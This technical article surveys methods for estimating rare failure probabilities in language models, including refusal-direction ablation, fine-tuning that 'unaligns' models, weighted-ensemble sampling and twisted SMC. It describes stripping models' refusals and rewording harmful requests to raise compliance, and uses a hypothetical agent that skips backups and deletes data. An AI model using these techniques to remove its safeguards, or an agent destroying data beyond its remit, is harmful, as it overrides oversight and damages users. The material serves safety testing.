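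Chowdhury and colleagues, who introduced the bound, later made a proposal by writing the opening of the target's reasoning for it. Burzyński and colleagues instead trained away most of the target's refusals. They also counted the log-ratio of every token, whereas the earlier software used at most 64 token log-probabilities by default. Using fewer tokens reduces noise, but the omitted log-ratios have a negative average wherever the proposal still differs from the target. Leaving them out therefore raises the result and may push it above the quantity it is supposed to bound.

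According to *3b1b Talent*, a careers page from the maths video channel 3Blue1Brown, Transluce applied the method to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 and found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The method identifies dangerous inputs, but Schwettmann notes that it doesn't measure how often users send them.

### Finding and removing a refusal direction

A proposal made by steering activations leaves the prompt unchanged, so its outputs can't mention an altered one. A transformer represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Earlier researchers found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on this vector's component along one direction. Angell and colleagues used that finding to turn safety-trained models into proposals.

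They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the fixed template tokens between the request and the answer. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations over each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Each "difference in means", scaled to length one, was a candidate refusal direction. They used 32 more requests of each type to choose a single direction. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without much changing its output on harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

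To steer the model, they subtracted part of this direction from the activations at every layer and token:

new h = h − λ(r · h)r

Here h is the activation vector, r is the refusal direction and r · h measures how far h points along r. Setting λ = 1 removes the component of h along r completely, and λ = 0 leaves h unchanged. Angell and colleagues often used a value in between, because a slightly modified model's answers are worded more like the target's.

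For sycophancy and hallucination, they added a direction instead of removing one. To find the direction, they prompted the model to show the trait and, separately, to be an ordinary helpful assistant. They kept the coherent answers that showed the trait under the first prompt and those that didn't under the second, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They used the altered prompts only for this step, and the proposal generates the test runs with the target's own prompt.

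They used two further adjustments to control the weights. They applied the per-token mixing described in the previous section, and they switched to sampling from the target after a set number of tokens. Each ratio after the switch equals 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before it.

Handing control back to the original model suits refusals because the first few words of a response often show whether the model will comply. Angell and colleagues show two answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a request about forged identity documents. One opens by declining and the other by offering general information, and after the second opening the model will probably continue to comply. If an agent makes its harmful choice at token 4,000, the tester has no such convenient point at which to hand back control.

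### Choosing the settings by cross-entropy

The tester now has three settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the hand-back point. The failure rate alone is a bad guide, since stronger steering produces more failures but also makes them less like the target's. Angell and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, a standard tool in rare-event simulation, which looks for the proposal q that minimises

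KL(Q*‖q) = E_{Q*}[log Q*] − E_{Q*}[log q]

This is the quantity L from the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, so minimising it roughly minimises the number of runs needed. The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is the average log-probability that q gives to the target's failures, which a tester can estimate by weighting failures from other proposals. With k pilot samples x₁, …, x_k, the best setting is the one with the lowest value of

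−(1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ) × log q(xᵢ)

where h is the judge's verdict. Suppose one setting fails in 80% of runs and another in only 20%, but the first gives the target's typical failures 10,000 times less probability. The average log-probability is then 9.2 lower for the first setting, and the method prefers the second.

Angell and colleagues generated pilot samples with randomly chosen settings and compared all the candidate settings on those samples. This required no new samples for each candidate, only scoring the existing text. For each target, they compared the settings on a tenth of the requests and used the best one for all the requests. They then compared estimates from 500 samples with plain estimates from 10,000. For all five models, the chosen setting had a lower mean squared error than a range of other steering strengths.

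The formula's weakness is that it includes only failures that occurred in the pilot runs, so a kind of failure that no pilot setting produces has no influence on the choice. Steering along one refusal direction makes such omissions more likely, because every candidate fails for much the same reason.

### How well the estimates matched plain sampling

The main test used the five models and 313 harmful requests described in the opening section. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safety-trained model should refuse. For each request, Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rate from 1,000 weighted samples from the proposal and compared it with the rate in 10,000 plain samples. Most estimates agreed with the plain-sample rates. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples were enough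 to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

At that level, however, the plain samples barely provide a check. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ should appear about once in 10,000 samples, and a single hit is compatible with probabilities from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Ten hits give a proportionally narrower range, from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. So the agreement is good evidence for probabilities of about 10⁻³ and above, but weaker evidence below that.

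Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. This was unavoidable in a comparison of ratios, but it removed the rarest failures and left only about 85 requests for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. For the excluded requests, the steered estimate could have been wrong by any factor, and the comparison would not have shown it.

The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 in the previous section is an extreme case. It may be right, but the experiment does not test it. Ten thousand samples with no hits show only that a probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, 60 million times the estimate. At the estimated rate, plain sampling would need an average of 200 billion answers to produce one hit.

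The sycophancy and hallucination tests used ordinary questions instead of harmful ones. Each trait had 20 leading questions. For example, one sycophancy question states an opinion about office hours and asks the model to agree, and one hallucination question asks about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if both scores were at least 50. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions. These results suggest that the method isn't limited to refusals. But the researchers chose questions that invite the trait, because a typical harmless question would have produced it too rarely to check.

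### What happens when the request is reworded

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much a request's wording matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without jailbreaking tricks. This test produced the shifts of several orders of magnitude mentioned in the opening section. For example, on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer rose from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 with the most harmful rewording.

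Taking the largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to pick out overestimates, so the researchers checked the top rewordings by plain sampling. On a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the worst rewording:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

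The higher values in these shifts are therefore real, but the lower values are less certain. Phi-4's value rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ after rewording, a factor of 300 million, but the true factor is smaller if the first number is an underestimate. Some rewrites also changed the meaning. One kept a question about how to starve a dog secretly but dropped a question about how to make it look well fed. Another replaced a mention of tricking a shop into a refund with a request for help to proceed legally, which a model could reasonably treat as more innocent.

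Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the worst case in deployment. If G(τ) is the share of requests with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher risk is

1 − G(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of requests have a risk above τ, 200 new requests have an 87% chance of including at least one such request. The researchers estimated G from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the remaining 70%. This was a fairly easy test because, if they split the rewordings at random, as they describe, nearly every request in the second group closely resembled others in the first. Real users would also ask about things that are in neither group.

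### Copying promising partial runs instead

Liu and colleagues use no steering in their October 2026 paper, and the target model generates every token. Their method, weighted-ensemble sampling, comes from physical simulation, where researchers have used it since 1996 to study events such as proteins binding together. At set checkpoints, the software sorts the unfinished texts into groups, copies some, drops others and adjusts the weights to compensate.

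With the backup agent, 1,000 runs of the target each start with a weight of 1/1,000 and pause after the backup decision. About ten will have skipped the backup, with a total weight of about 0.01. The sampler then brings each group to 500 runs by copying runs from the small group at random and dropping runs from the large one. Each run without a backup now has a weight of 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. When the target continues, each of these runs deletes the data with probability 0.002, so on average one of the 500 does, which gives an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

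The relative standard error is about 109%, compared with about 710% for 1,000 plain runs. Matching that accuracy would take about 42,000 plain runs. The steered proposal in the original example did far better, with an error of 6%, but the weighted ensemble is more likely than the steered model to include the neglected failure. Half the runs made the backup, so the test has a 0.5% chance of containing a double wipe, compared with 0.1% for the steered model and 1% for plain sampling.

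Copying a partial text takes almost no work, but to copy a partial agent run, the tester must also copy the files and processes, which may be impossible if the agent has already sent an email. Liu and colleagues tested only generated text.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software sorts the texts into groups. Each group's total weight stays the same at a checkpoint, and texts within a group are copied in proportion to their weights, so no outcome gains or loses probability on average. The sorting does affect accuracy, and ideally each group would contain texts with the same chance of ending in failure. Because that chance is unknown, the researchers first sort by the model's internal activations, which may help predict how a text will end, and later by the judge's score of the text so far.

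On the toxic-story task described in the previous section, good sorting made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by the judge's score throughout made it less than half as efficient, and random sorting less than a fifth. Liu and colleagues measure errors on this task against a "true" probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which comes from 1,048,576 plain samples. That corresponds to 13 toxic stories and a standard error of 28%. They report that the steered average was 35% off this figure and that the weighted-ensemble average was within 1% to 4% of it for their best configurations, though with such a large standard error, agreement within 1% is partly luck.

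### The rerun of the steered method

Liu and colleagues also reran the method of Angell and colleagues on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per test and five repeats. The errors below compare the average of the five estimates with an estimate from 10,000 plain samples. The last column shows the standard error of plain sampling with the same total of 5,120 samples, calculated from the naive Monte Carlo formula.

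| Category | Target's failure rate | Steered model's failure rate | Steered error | Weighted-ensemble error | Plain sampling's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The steered method's poor results reveal little about what effective steering could do, because its proposals failed only slightly more often than the target in one category and less often in the other two. Dividing each steered estimate by the steered failure rate gives average failure weights of about 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5. Weights this close to 1 suggest that the chosen settings left the model almost unchanged on these requests. Importance sampling from such a proposal has no advantage over plain sampling.

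The small budget may be responsible. In the illegal-goods category, the steered failure rate of 0.391% and the effective sample size of 1.00 would be consistent with a single harmful answer among 256 samples. If so, most of the 1,024 samples were used to choose the proposal. Angell and colleagues chose one proposal for a whole benchmark, so the samples used to choose it served hundreds of requests. The methods may also differ. Liu and colleagues describe repeatedly shifting the proposal toward samples with higher harm scores, whereas Angell and colleagues picked from a fixed grid of steering settings in one step.

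A rival group ran the baseline with few repeats, and perhaps with a different procedure, on events common enough for plain sampling to handle. In two of the three categories, plain sampling should have beaten both methods. Still, the rerun shows that the 10- to 20-fold saving isn't automatic, and that a tester should check the proposal's failure rate before trusting the estimate. A fairer comparison would use failures with a known probability of perhaps 10⁻⁵ and let each group tune its own method.

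Liu and colleagues' other comparison is harder to dismiss. It covers a situation that safety teams sometimes face, where they widen their definition of failure after a test and want to reuse the old samples. For a second toxic-story prompt, Liu and colleagues tuned each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold without generating new samples.

| Threshold | Probability by plain sampling | Steered estimate | Shortfall |
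|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ | none (3% too high) |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 58% |

At the lowest threshold, the weighted-ensemble estimates that used internal activations were within about 2% of the plain figure, which has a standard error of about 6%. The steered method worked well for the event it was tuned for, so poor tuning can't explain the decline. The most likely cause is under-coverage, meaning that the proposal had learned to write very toxic stories and wrote too few mildly toxic ones. A tester who expects the definition of failure to change can choose the proposal using the widest plausible definition from the start, but the sample will then contain fewer severe failures.

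## Proposals made by training the model

A tester can also make a proposal by training a copy of the target to fail. Training can change behaviour in more complicated ways than steering along a single direction, as Angell and colleagues did, because it alters how the model responds to each context. But training needs an objective, and the obvious choice of a high failure rate produces a poor proposal.

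### Why ordinary training settles on a few failures

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of example texts. Fine-tuning on a large random sample of the target's own failures would be almost ideal, because it would minimise KL(Q*‖q), which is also the objective of the cross-entropy method. But collecting those failures would take far too many runs of the target.

The alternative is to draw training examples from the partly trained proposal. Yang and colleagues tried this, training in each round on the outputs that scored closest to the event. The proposal concentrated on those outputs, and the estimates were far too low. Weighting the examples by their importance weights should correct this, but with those weights the proposal hardly changed. After 300 rounds of 128 outputs, a word with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ was only 1.6 times as common as before, and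 two rarer words each appeared once in 64,000 outputs.

Reinforcement learning has a similar fault. For example, a proposal for the backup agent with two ways to fail might skip the backup and delete the data in 20% of runs, but wipe both copies in only one run in a million. If every failure earns the same reward, training reinforces the first kind 200,000 times as often as the second. Once nearly every run fails, the reward is close to its maximum, so further training does little to make other kinds of failure more common.

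Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that training maximises r − β × KL(q‖p), where r is the failure rate. The best q is then proportional to p(τ) × e^(F(τ)/β). This q makes every failure more likely by the same factor, as an ideal proposal would. Dorman and colleagues point out that objectives of this form also appear in rare-event sampling.

However, training may stop well short of the optimum, and this divergence, the reverse KL, penalizes a proposal only slightly for leaving out failures. Double wipes are a third of the target's failures. For a proposal that almost never produces them, the reverse KL among failures is log 1.5, or about 0.41, while the chi-square divergence, which determines the variance, is about 22,000.

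Researchers call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a model can score well on it by covering only some groups of outputs. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) warn that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, can drop groups of outputs for this reason. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a proposal to find a model's bad outputs so that they could make those outputs less likely. They used the opposite, "mass-covering" direction of the KL because they wanted to find as many kinds of bad output as possible.

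### Iterative Unalignment

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a training method called Iterative Unalignment. It freezes the target's weights and adds a small trainable change to them, using the standard technique of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The change to each adapted weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 Small, a change of rank 16 has 24,576 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. The change starts at zero, so the first proposal is the target itself.

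Each round of training has four steps:

1. Generate 128 outputs from the current proposal and score them with both models.
2. For each output y, compute a surrogate S(y), which measures progress toward the event, and a penalty R(y), which measures departure from the target.
3. Adjust the added weights to raise the average of S(y) − λR(y).
4. Adjust λ, the strength of the penalty, using the importance weights in the batch.

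After 300 rounds, the tester freezes the proposal, generates new outputs and computes the usual weighted estimate. The outputs must be new because the proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes a proposal fixed before the runs begin. If the coverage condition holds, a bad surrogate or penalty makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### A training signal before the first failure

For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the chance that the first batch contains a success is about one in 8 million. The yes-or-no verdict is then zero for every output and gives no direction for training. The surrogate supplies one. For the event "the word v appears somewhere in the output", Yang and colleagues used the average log-probability of v across all L positions, whether or not the model chose it:

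S(y) = (1/L) × [log q(v | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) summed over positions ℓ = 1 to L]

Because of the logarithm, training pushes up the rarest words about as strongly as common ones. If q is the current probability of v at some position, the derivative of that probability with respect to v's logit is q(1 − q), which is about 10⁻⁹ for a very rare word. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − q, which is almost 1 for the same word.

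The update treats the generated texts as fixed and adjusts only the next-token probabilities along them, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the random choice of tokens or through a judge. The judge's verdict still defines the event, and only the search uses the surrogate.

As the earlier delete-command example showed, a surrogate can work with low precision (rewarding some harmless outputs) but needs high recall (rewarding all the important ways of failing). The penalty cannot make up for low recall, because it only limits changes to the model and does not steer it toward failures that the surrogate leaves unrewarded.

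In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for the word "connect" and reused it for other events. The error grew when they widened the event to include alternative words, which the surrogate had never rewarded. It also grew when they required other words as well as "connect", but the proposal remained useful. In that case, the surrogate targeted a necessary condition for the event.

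### Why the penalty uses the reverse KL

The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of the output:

R(y) = KL(q(· | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) ‖ p(· | y₁…y_{ℓ−1})), summed over positions ℓ = 1 to L

The average of R over the proposal's outputs is the reverse KL, KL(q‖p). Yang and colleagues chose it because it is much easier to measure, even though chi-square governs the variance and the missing double wipes barely affected the reverse KL.

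A batch of 128 runs from the skewed backup proposal has about a one in 8,000 chance of containing a double wipe. Without one, all the failures have equal weights, so the estimated chi-square divergence is zero instead of 22,000. The estimate is least reliable when the proposal is worst. The reverse KL is an average over the runs the proposal produces, so almost any batch estimates it well.

The penalty for missing failures can be small even when the reverse KL is measured accurately. Dropping a third of the failures adds a penalty of 0.41, while collapsing onto a phrase that accounts for a millionth of them adds about 14. The reverse KL therefore prevents the proposal from concentrating on a tiny fraction of the failures but can still let it miss many of them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee coverage.

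Their experiments with other penalties partly support the choice of reverse KL. A per-position chi-square penalty produced weights that ranged over many more orders of magnitude. Measuring the forward KL on the target's own outputs failed because those outputs almost never contained the event. Penalising only outputs in the event also did worse, because early batches had none and so received no penalty. But a forward KL computed at each position of the proposal's outputs did about as well as the reverse KL, and the two gave average estimates of 0.94μ and 0.98μ.

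There is a further problem, because the proposal that maximises S − λR is not the ideal one. Suppose the target writes v with probability π at some position, and the proposal could set its own probability x freely there. The push and the penalty balance when

1/(Lx) = λ × log[x(1 − π) / (π(1 − x))]

With L = 10 and λ = 1, the solution is x ≈ 0.014 where π is 10⁻⁵, and x ≈ 0.006 where π is 10⁻⁹. The target is 10,000 times as likely to use the word in the first context as in the second, but the proposal is only about twice as likely. The ratio π/x therefore differs by a factor of more than 4,000 between the two contexts, and the importance weights would differ by the same factor. Training for only 300 rounds with a low-rank change probably reduces this difference. Such a change may raise the word's logit by a similar amount in every context, which would roughly preserve the target's proportions.

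### Adjusting the penalty

When the penalty is too weak, the proposal collapses onto a few outputs and the estimates are far too low. When it is too strong, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues found that fixed penalties failed at both extremes, so they change λ after every batch:

new λ = λ × e^(0.01 × (ρ − E))

E is the effective sample size divided by the number of outputs, and ρ is its target value. When the weights are too uneven, E is below ρ and the penalty grows. Until 10% of the outputs in the batch contain the event, E is computed over the whole batch and ρ is 0.005. After that, E is computed over only the outputs with the event, and ρ rises to 0.1. λ starts at 10 and cannot fall below 0.1.

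These settings limit how much the controller can adjust the penalty. In a batch of 128, E can't be lower than 1/128, or 0.0078, even if one output has all the weight. The early target of 0.005 is below that, so until the event becomes common the penalty can only weaken, by at most 1% per round. Later it can strengthen by at most 0.1% per round. Over 300 rounds λ cannot fall below about 0.5, so it never reaches the floor of 0.1. Much of the method's stability must therefore come from the penalty itself and the short training, and longer runs would probably need different settings.

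### Tests on 319 events

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events. In 246 of these, the event was the appearance of a particular token, such as "Sorceress" or "SolidGoldMagikarp", and they could calculate accurate reference values as low as about 10⁻⁹ from the target's next-token probabilities. Another ten events required three words, either in a fixed order or in any order, and the remaining 63 required a simple word-counting classifier to rate the text as profane.

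The target models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion. GPT-2 generated 10, 30 or 50 tokens from the prompt "Once upon a time", and Gemma-2 generated 10 tokens from the prompt "Tell me a story".

The next table covers single-token events on GPT-2 with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. It gives the number of runs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Each number is a geometric mean over ten events per length.

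| Output length | Runs of the trained proposal | Naive Monte Carlo runs | Saving in computing time, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 8.7 × 10⁷ | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 7.7 × 10⁷ | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 9.2 × 10⁷ | 949 times |

With training included, the saving also stayed above a factor of 800 at stricter accuracy levels. Across all lengths and probabilities, the trained proposals needed fewer runs than naive Monte Carlo for 230 of the 235 single-token events compared. With only 128 runs per estimate, the typical error limit for the rarest GPT-2 events was a factor of about 15.

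Gemma-2 benefited less than GPT-2. At 10 tokens it needed 1,445 runs instead of 1.35 × 10⁸, about 93,000 times fewer, compared with 250,000 times fewer for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary of 256,000 tokens may be responsible. The models also differ in size, training and prompt, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Still, the loss of accuracy on the larger model is discouraging for testing much larger ones.

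They also compared their method with that of Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly cuts off part of an output and regenerates it. With 38% more computing time, that method estimated the probabilities of two words (6 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵) about as well as the trained proposals did. It never produced any of three words with probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the trained proposals estimated all three probabilities to within 36%. The comparison used one fixed schedule of settings for Dorman and colleagues' method, and tuning that schedule might have improved the method's results.

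### When training pays for itself

On GPT-2 with 10 tokens, training a proposal took 213 seconds on one A100 GPU, enough time for about 46,000 naive runs. The equivalent number of runs is about the same at every length, because training and sampling slow down in proportion. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 3/μ runs to meet the factor-of-ten standard, mostly to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. For single tokens, training a proposal therefore saves time when μ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

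For rarer events, training takes almost all the time. At 50 tokens, training takes 18 minutes and 1,103 weighted runs take about half a minute. But the average total was 37 minutes because some events needed far more than 1,103 runs. Naive Monte Carlo would have needed about 25 days.

The three-word events included some common ones, where the method loses. These GPT-2 results are for 10 tokens and the same accuracy standard:

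| Required words | Probability | Naive runs | Weighted runs | Saving in runs | Saving with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.017 times |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| the, was, and (any order) | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8 times | 0.007 times |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |

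In the third row, training a proposal used about 146 times as much computing time as running the target. The 196-fold saving in the last row was the largest for any unordered event. Yang and colleagues explain that the proposal has to cover all six orders of the words. The surrogate may also contribute, because for ordered events it rewards only the next word still needed, but for unordered events it keeps rewarding all three, including those that have already appeared.

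Each proposal is trained for one event and one prompt, so each estimate requires far more preparation than with a steering direction shared across hundreds of requests. A tester with a thousand tasks would have to train either a thousand proposals or one proposal across many tasks, an approach Yang and colleagues did not try.

### Weights, activations and logits

The same objective can train smaller changes than LoRA's. Yang and colleagues tested one vector added to the activations after every layer, and one added to the output logits. Each vector was the same at every position.

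A fixed logit vector can make "Sorceress" more likely throughout the text, but the ideal proposal would stop doing so once the word has appeared. An activation vector is also constant, but it is more flexible because later layers combine it with the context. With changes to the weights, the adjustment itself can vary with the context.

LoRA did best. On single-token events with 10-token outputs, it saved more runs than the logit vector at every accuracy level, on both models. At 50 tokens, it also kept more of its advantage than either vector as the accuracy standard tightened. For profanity on Gemma-2, the logit vector needed more runs than naive Monte Carlo at strict standards, while LoRA still needed fewer.

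How the tester searches for the change matters too. Yang and colleagues also tuned activation and logit vectors without gradients, by trying random vectors and moving toward those that scored best. This version of the cross-entropy method helped with some 10-token events but gave no measurable saving at 50 tokens. The result may not apply to the steering of Angell and colleagues, who didn't search for their directions this way.

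A more flexible proposal can do worse because it can collapse more completely. LoRA trained with the cross-entropy method did worse than the simple steering vectors. Retraining every weight with the paper's own objective worked about as well as LoRA but took more compute.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao and colleagues adapted twisted sequential Monte Carlo to language models in a 2024 paper. The ideal proposal is defined by g(s), the chance of eventual failure after a partial text s. The method trains a network to approximate g, and this approximation, ψ, is called the "twist".

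The sampler writes K texts in parallel. After a partial text s, it chooses the next token y with probability proportional to p(y | s) × ψ(s followed by y). It then gives the text a weight for that step,

w = [p(y | s) × ψ(s followed by y), summed over all tokens y] / ψ(s)

where ψ is 1 for the empty text. Next it resamples, copying texts with high weights and dropping texts with low ones. At the last token the real verdict replaces ψ. The estimate of μ is the product of the average weights at each step.

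If ψ equals g, the first average is μ and all the later ones are 1, so the estimate has no error. The estimate is still unbiased with a poor twist, provided ψ is above zero wherever failure remains possible. But a poor twist may cause the sampler to drop texts that would have failed and fill the group with copies of a few others, which makes the estimate noisy.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising ψ on partial texts of outputs with the wanted property and lowering it on partial texts that the current sampler generates. Yang and colleagues object that, with a yes-or-no event, raising ψ requires examples of failure, which the tester lacks. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues supports this objection. In limited tests, a strict cut-off on the reward worked worse than a graded score, and they suspected that one reason was that no output passed the cut-off in some batches.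 A graded score avoids this problem, but someone has to supply it, and it serves much the same purpose as a surrogate.

Rare outputs are a problem even with a graded score. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) tried to sample highly toxic stories from a small story-writing model. A filter that accepted stories in the ideal proportions kept only 0.06% of the model's ordinary output. They trained a twist, fine-tuned the model on the resulting samples, then trained a new twist for the fine-tuned model. The divergence KL(Q*‖q) fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one cycle and to 7.02 after a second.

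The acceptance rate implies that the original model's divergence is at most log(1/0.0006), or about 7.4. By this measure, the first twisted proposal was worse than no twist, although resampling may have made up for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues wanted toxic and varied samples rather than probabilities, and the samples did improve.

Liu and colleagues tested twisted sampling as an estimator alongside activation steering. On their toxic-story task, twisted sampling gave an average of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 tests, about 10% above the plain-sampling figure. But single tests had a standard deviation of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the average was uncertain by about half the true value, and its closeness to the plain-sampling figure was largely luck. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were 54% too low for disinformation and 79% too low for hate and harassment. For illegal goods, five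 tests of 1,024 samples produced no harmful answers, although the same number of plain samples would have produced about 13. The twist may have learned very little with such small budgets.

Yang and colleagues also tried a version of twisted sampling, which was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo on ten rare tokens. It looked two tokens ahead and used the surrogate, rather than a trained twist, to decide which texts to copy, so the result is better evidence about resampling on a surrogate than about learned twists.

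### From rare words to deleted data

Single-token events are hard to sample because a word can appear at any position after any text, and a good proposal has to cover all these possibilities. The results show that a trained proposal can do this at probabilities near 10⁻⁹. The events are unusually easy in another respect, because the model computes the probability of the decisive token at every step, so the surrogate measures the event almost directly.

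There is no such number for an agent that deletes important data. The agent may have to misread an instruction, skip a check, pick the wrong directory and then issue the command, with each step only moderately unlikely. The three-word events are closer to this case, and the savings on them were much smaller.

A workable surrogate might use the proposal's probability of each command on a list of destructive commands, such as a recursive file deletion or a database "drop table" statement. The tester would compute these probabilities at each point where the agent could issue a command, and could combine them in at least two ways. Taking the logarithm of their sum lets training succeed by raising the probability of whichever command is easiest, so the proposal may neglect the rest. Adding their separate logarithms pushes up the probability of every command, including ones the target would never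 use in that setting, which wastes runs.

Either version would have poor precision, because agents often delete temporary files. Low recall is the greater danger, because an agent can destroy data in ways the list may omit, such as overwriting a file, restoring an old backup or running a script with a harmless-sounding name. The surrogate could also miss accidental failures, as EleutherAI's proposals did. A tester could check for gaps by using the surrogate to score transcripts of past incidents, but this would find only gaps that have already caused an incident.

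The other obstacle is the number of outputs that training requires. Iterative Unalignment used 38,400 outputs to train each proposal, which takes little compute when each output is 50 tokens of text. If each output were a one-minute agent run, training would take 27 days of running time, and each run would need its own copy of the files because the agent might delete them. The penalty would also have to control thousands of tokens instead of 50, and most of them would be irrelevant to the deletion.

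## Steering only at the decisions that matter

Most tokens in an agent's run don't affect whether it fails, but every token the steered model writes multiplies the weight by another factor, which adds noise. A tester who knows roughly which decisions lead to the failure can avoid much of this noise by steering only at those decisions.

### One action, many wordings

The commands `rm -rf data` and `rm -r -f data` delete the same directory. The environment responds to both in the same way, but a token-level weight treats them as different outcomes. Suppose the backup agent has skipped the backup and can delete the data with either command:

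| Command | Target's probability | Proposal's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf data` | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| `rm -r -f data` | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.0017 |
| Either | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.005 |

The last row gives the action-level ratio, which compares the action's total probability under each model. Token-level and action-level weights both give unbiased estimates here, but token-level weights require about 2.7 times as many runs for the same precision.

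To define this for a whole run, let z be the run with the wording removed, leaving only the tool calls and the environment's responses. The action-level weight is W(z) = P(z)/Q(z), where P(z) and Q(z) add up the probabilities of all runs that reduce to z. W(z) is also the average token-level weight w among the proposal's runs that reduce to z. If the judge's verdict F depends only on z, the law of total variance gives

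Var(wF) = Var(WF) + E[F × Var(w | z)]

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging over equivalent wordings never raises the variance.

W is hard to compute. Shell commands have a huge number of equivalent forms, and whether two forms are equivalent can depend on the current directory. Earlier wording can also affect later actions. For example, an agent that remarks at step 3 that the user is in a hurry may be more careless at step 20. If the software keeps only the calls and responses in the model's context, W is a simple product of per-step ratios. Otherwise, computing W requires summing over every possible wording of the whole run.

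When a model reasons freely before a call, the call's total probability is a sum over every possible passage of reasoning, which is infeasible to compute. A tester could instead estimate it for each model by sampling passages of reasoning from that model and averaging the call's probability after each one. For the target, this gives an unbiased estimate of the importance weight's numerator, though the sample may miss the rare reasoning that makes the call likely. For the proposal, the estimate goes in the denominator, and the reciprocal of a noisy estimate is too large on average, so the failure estimate would be biased upward.

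A fixed call format can avoid the sum. If a single token names the tool, the tester can steer that token alone and sample everything else from the target. The weight then has one factor and no noise from wording. This works well only when the preceding reasoning has not already determined which tool to call.

### Adding up the chance of the dangerous call

If a recognisable call defines the failure, a tester can learn from ordinary runs in which the call never happens. Let dₖ be the probability that the target's call at step k is on a list of dangerous calls, given everything before it, including the reasoning. The first-hit estimator adds these probabilities along each run:

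G = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

T is the step of the first dangerous call, or the last step if there is none. G is unbiased because the yes-or-no verdict is a sum of indicators, one for each step at which the first dangerous call could occur, and at most one of them is 1. Given the text before step k, the indicator for step k has expected value dₖ if no dangerous call has happened yet, and 0 otherwise. Replacing each indicator with this expected value leaves the average unchanged, so E[G] = μ.

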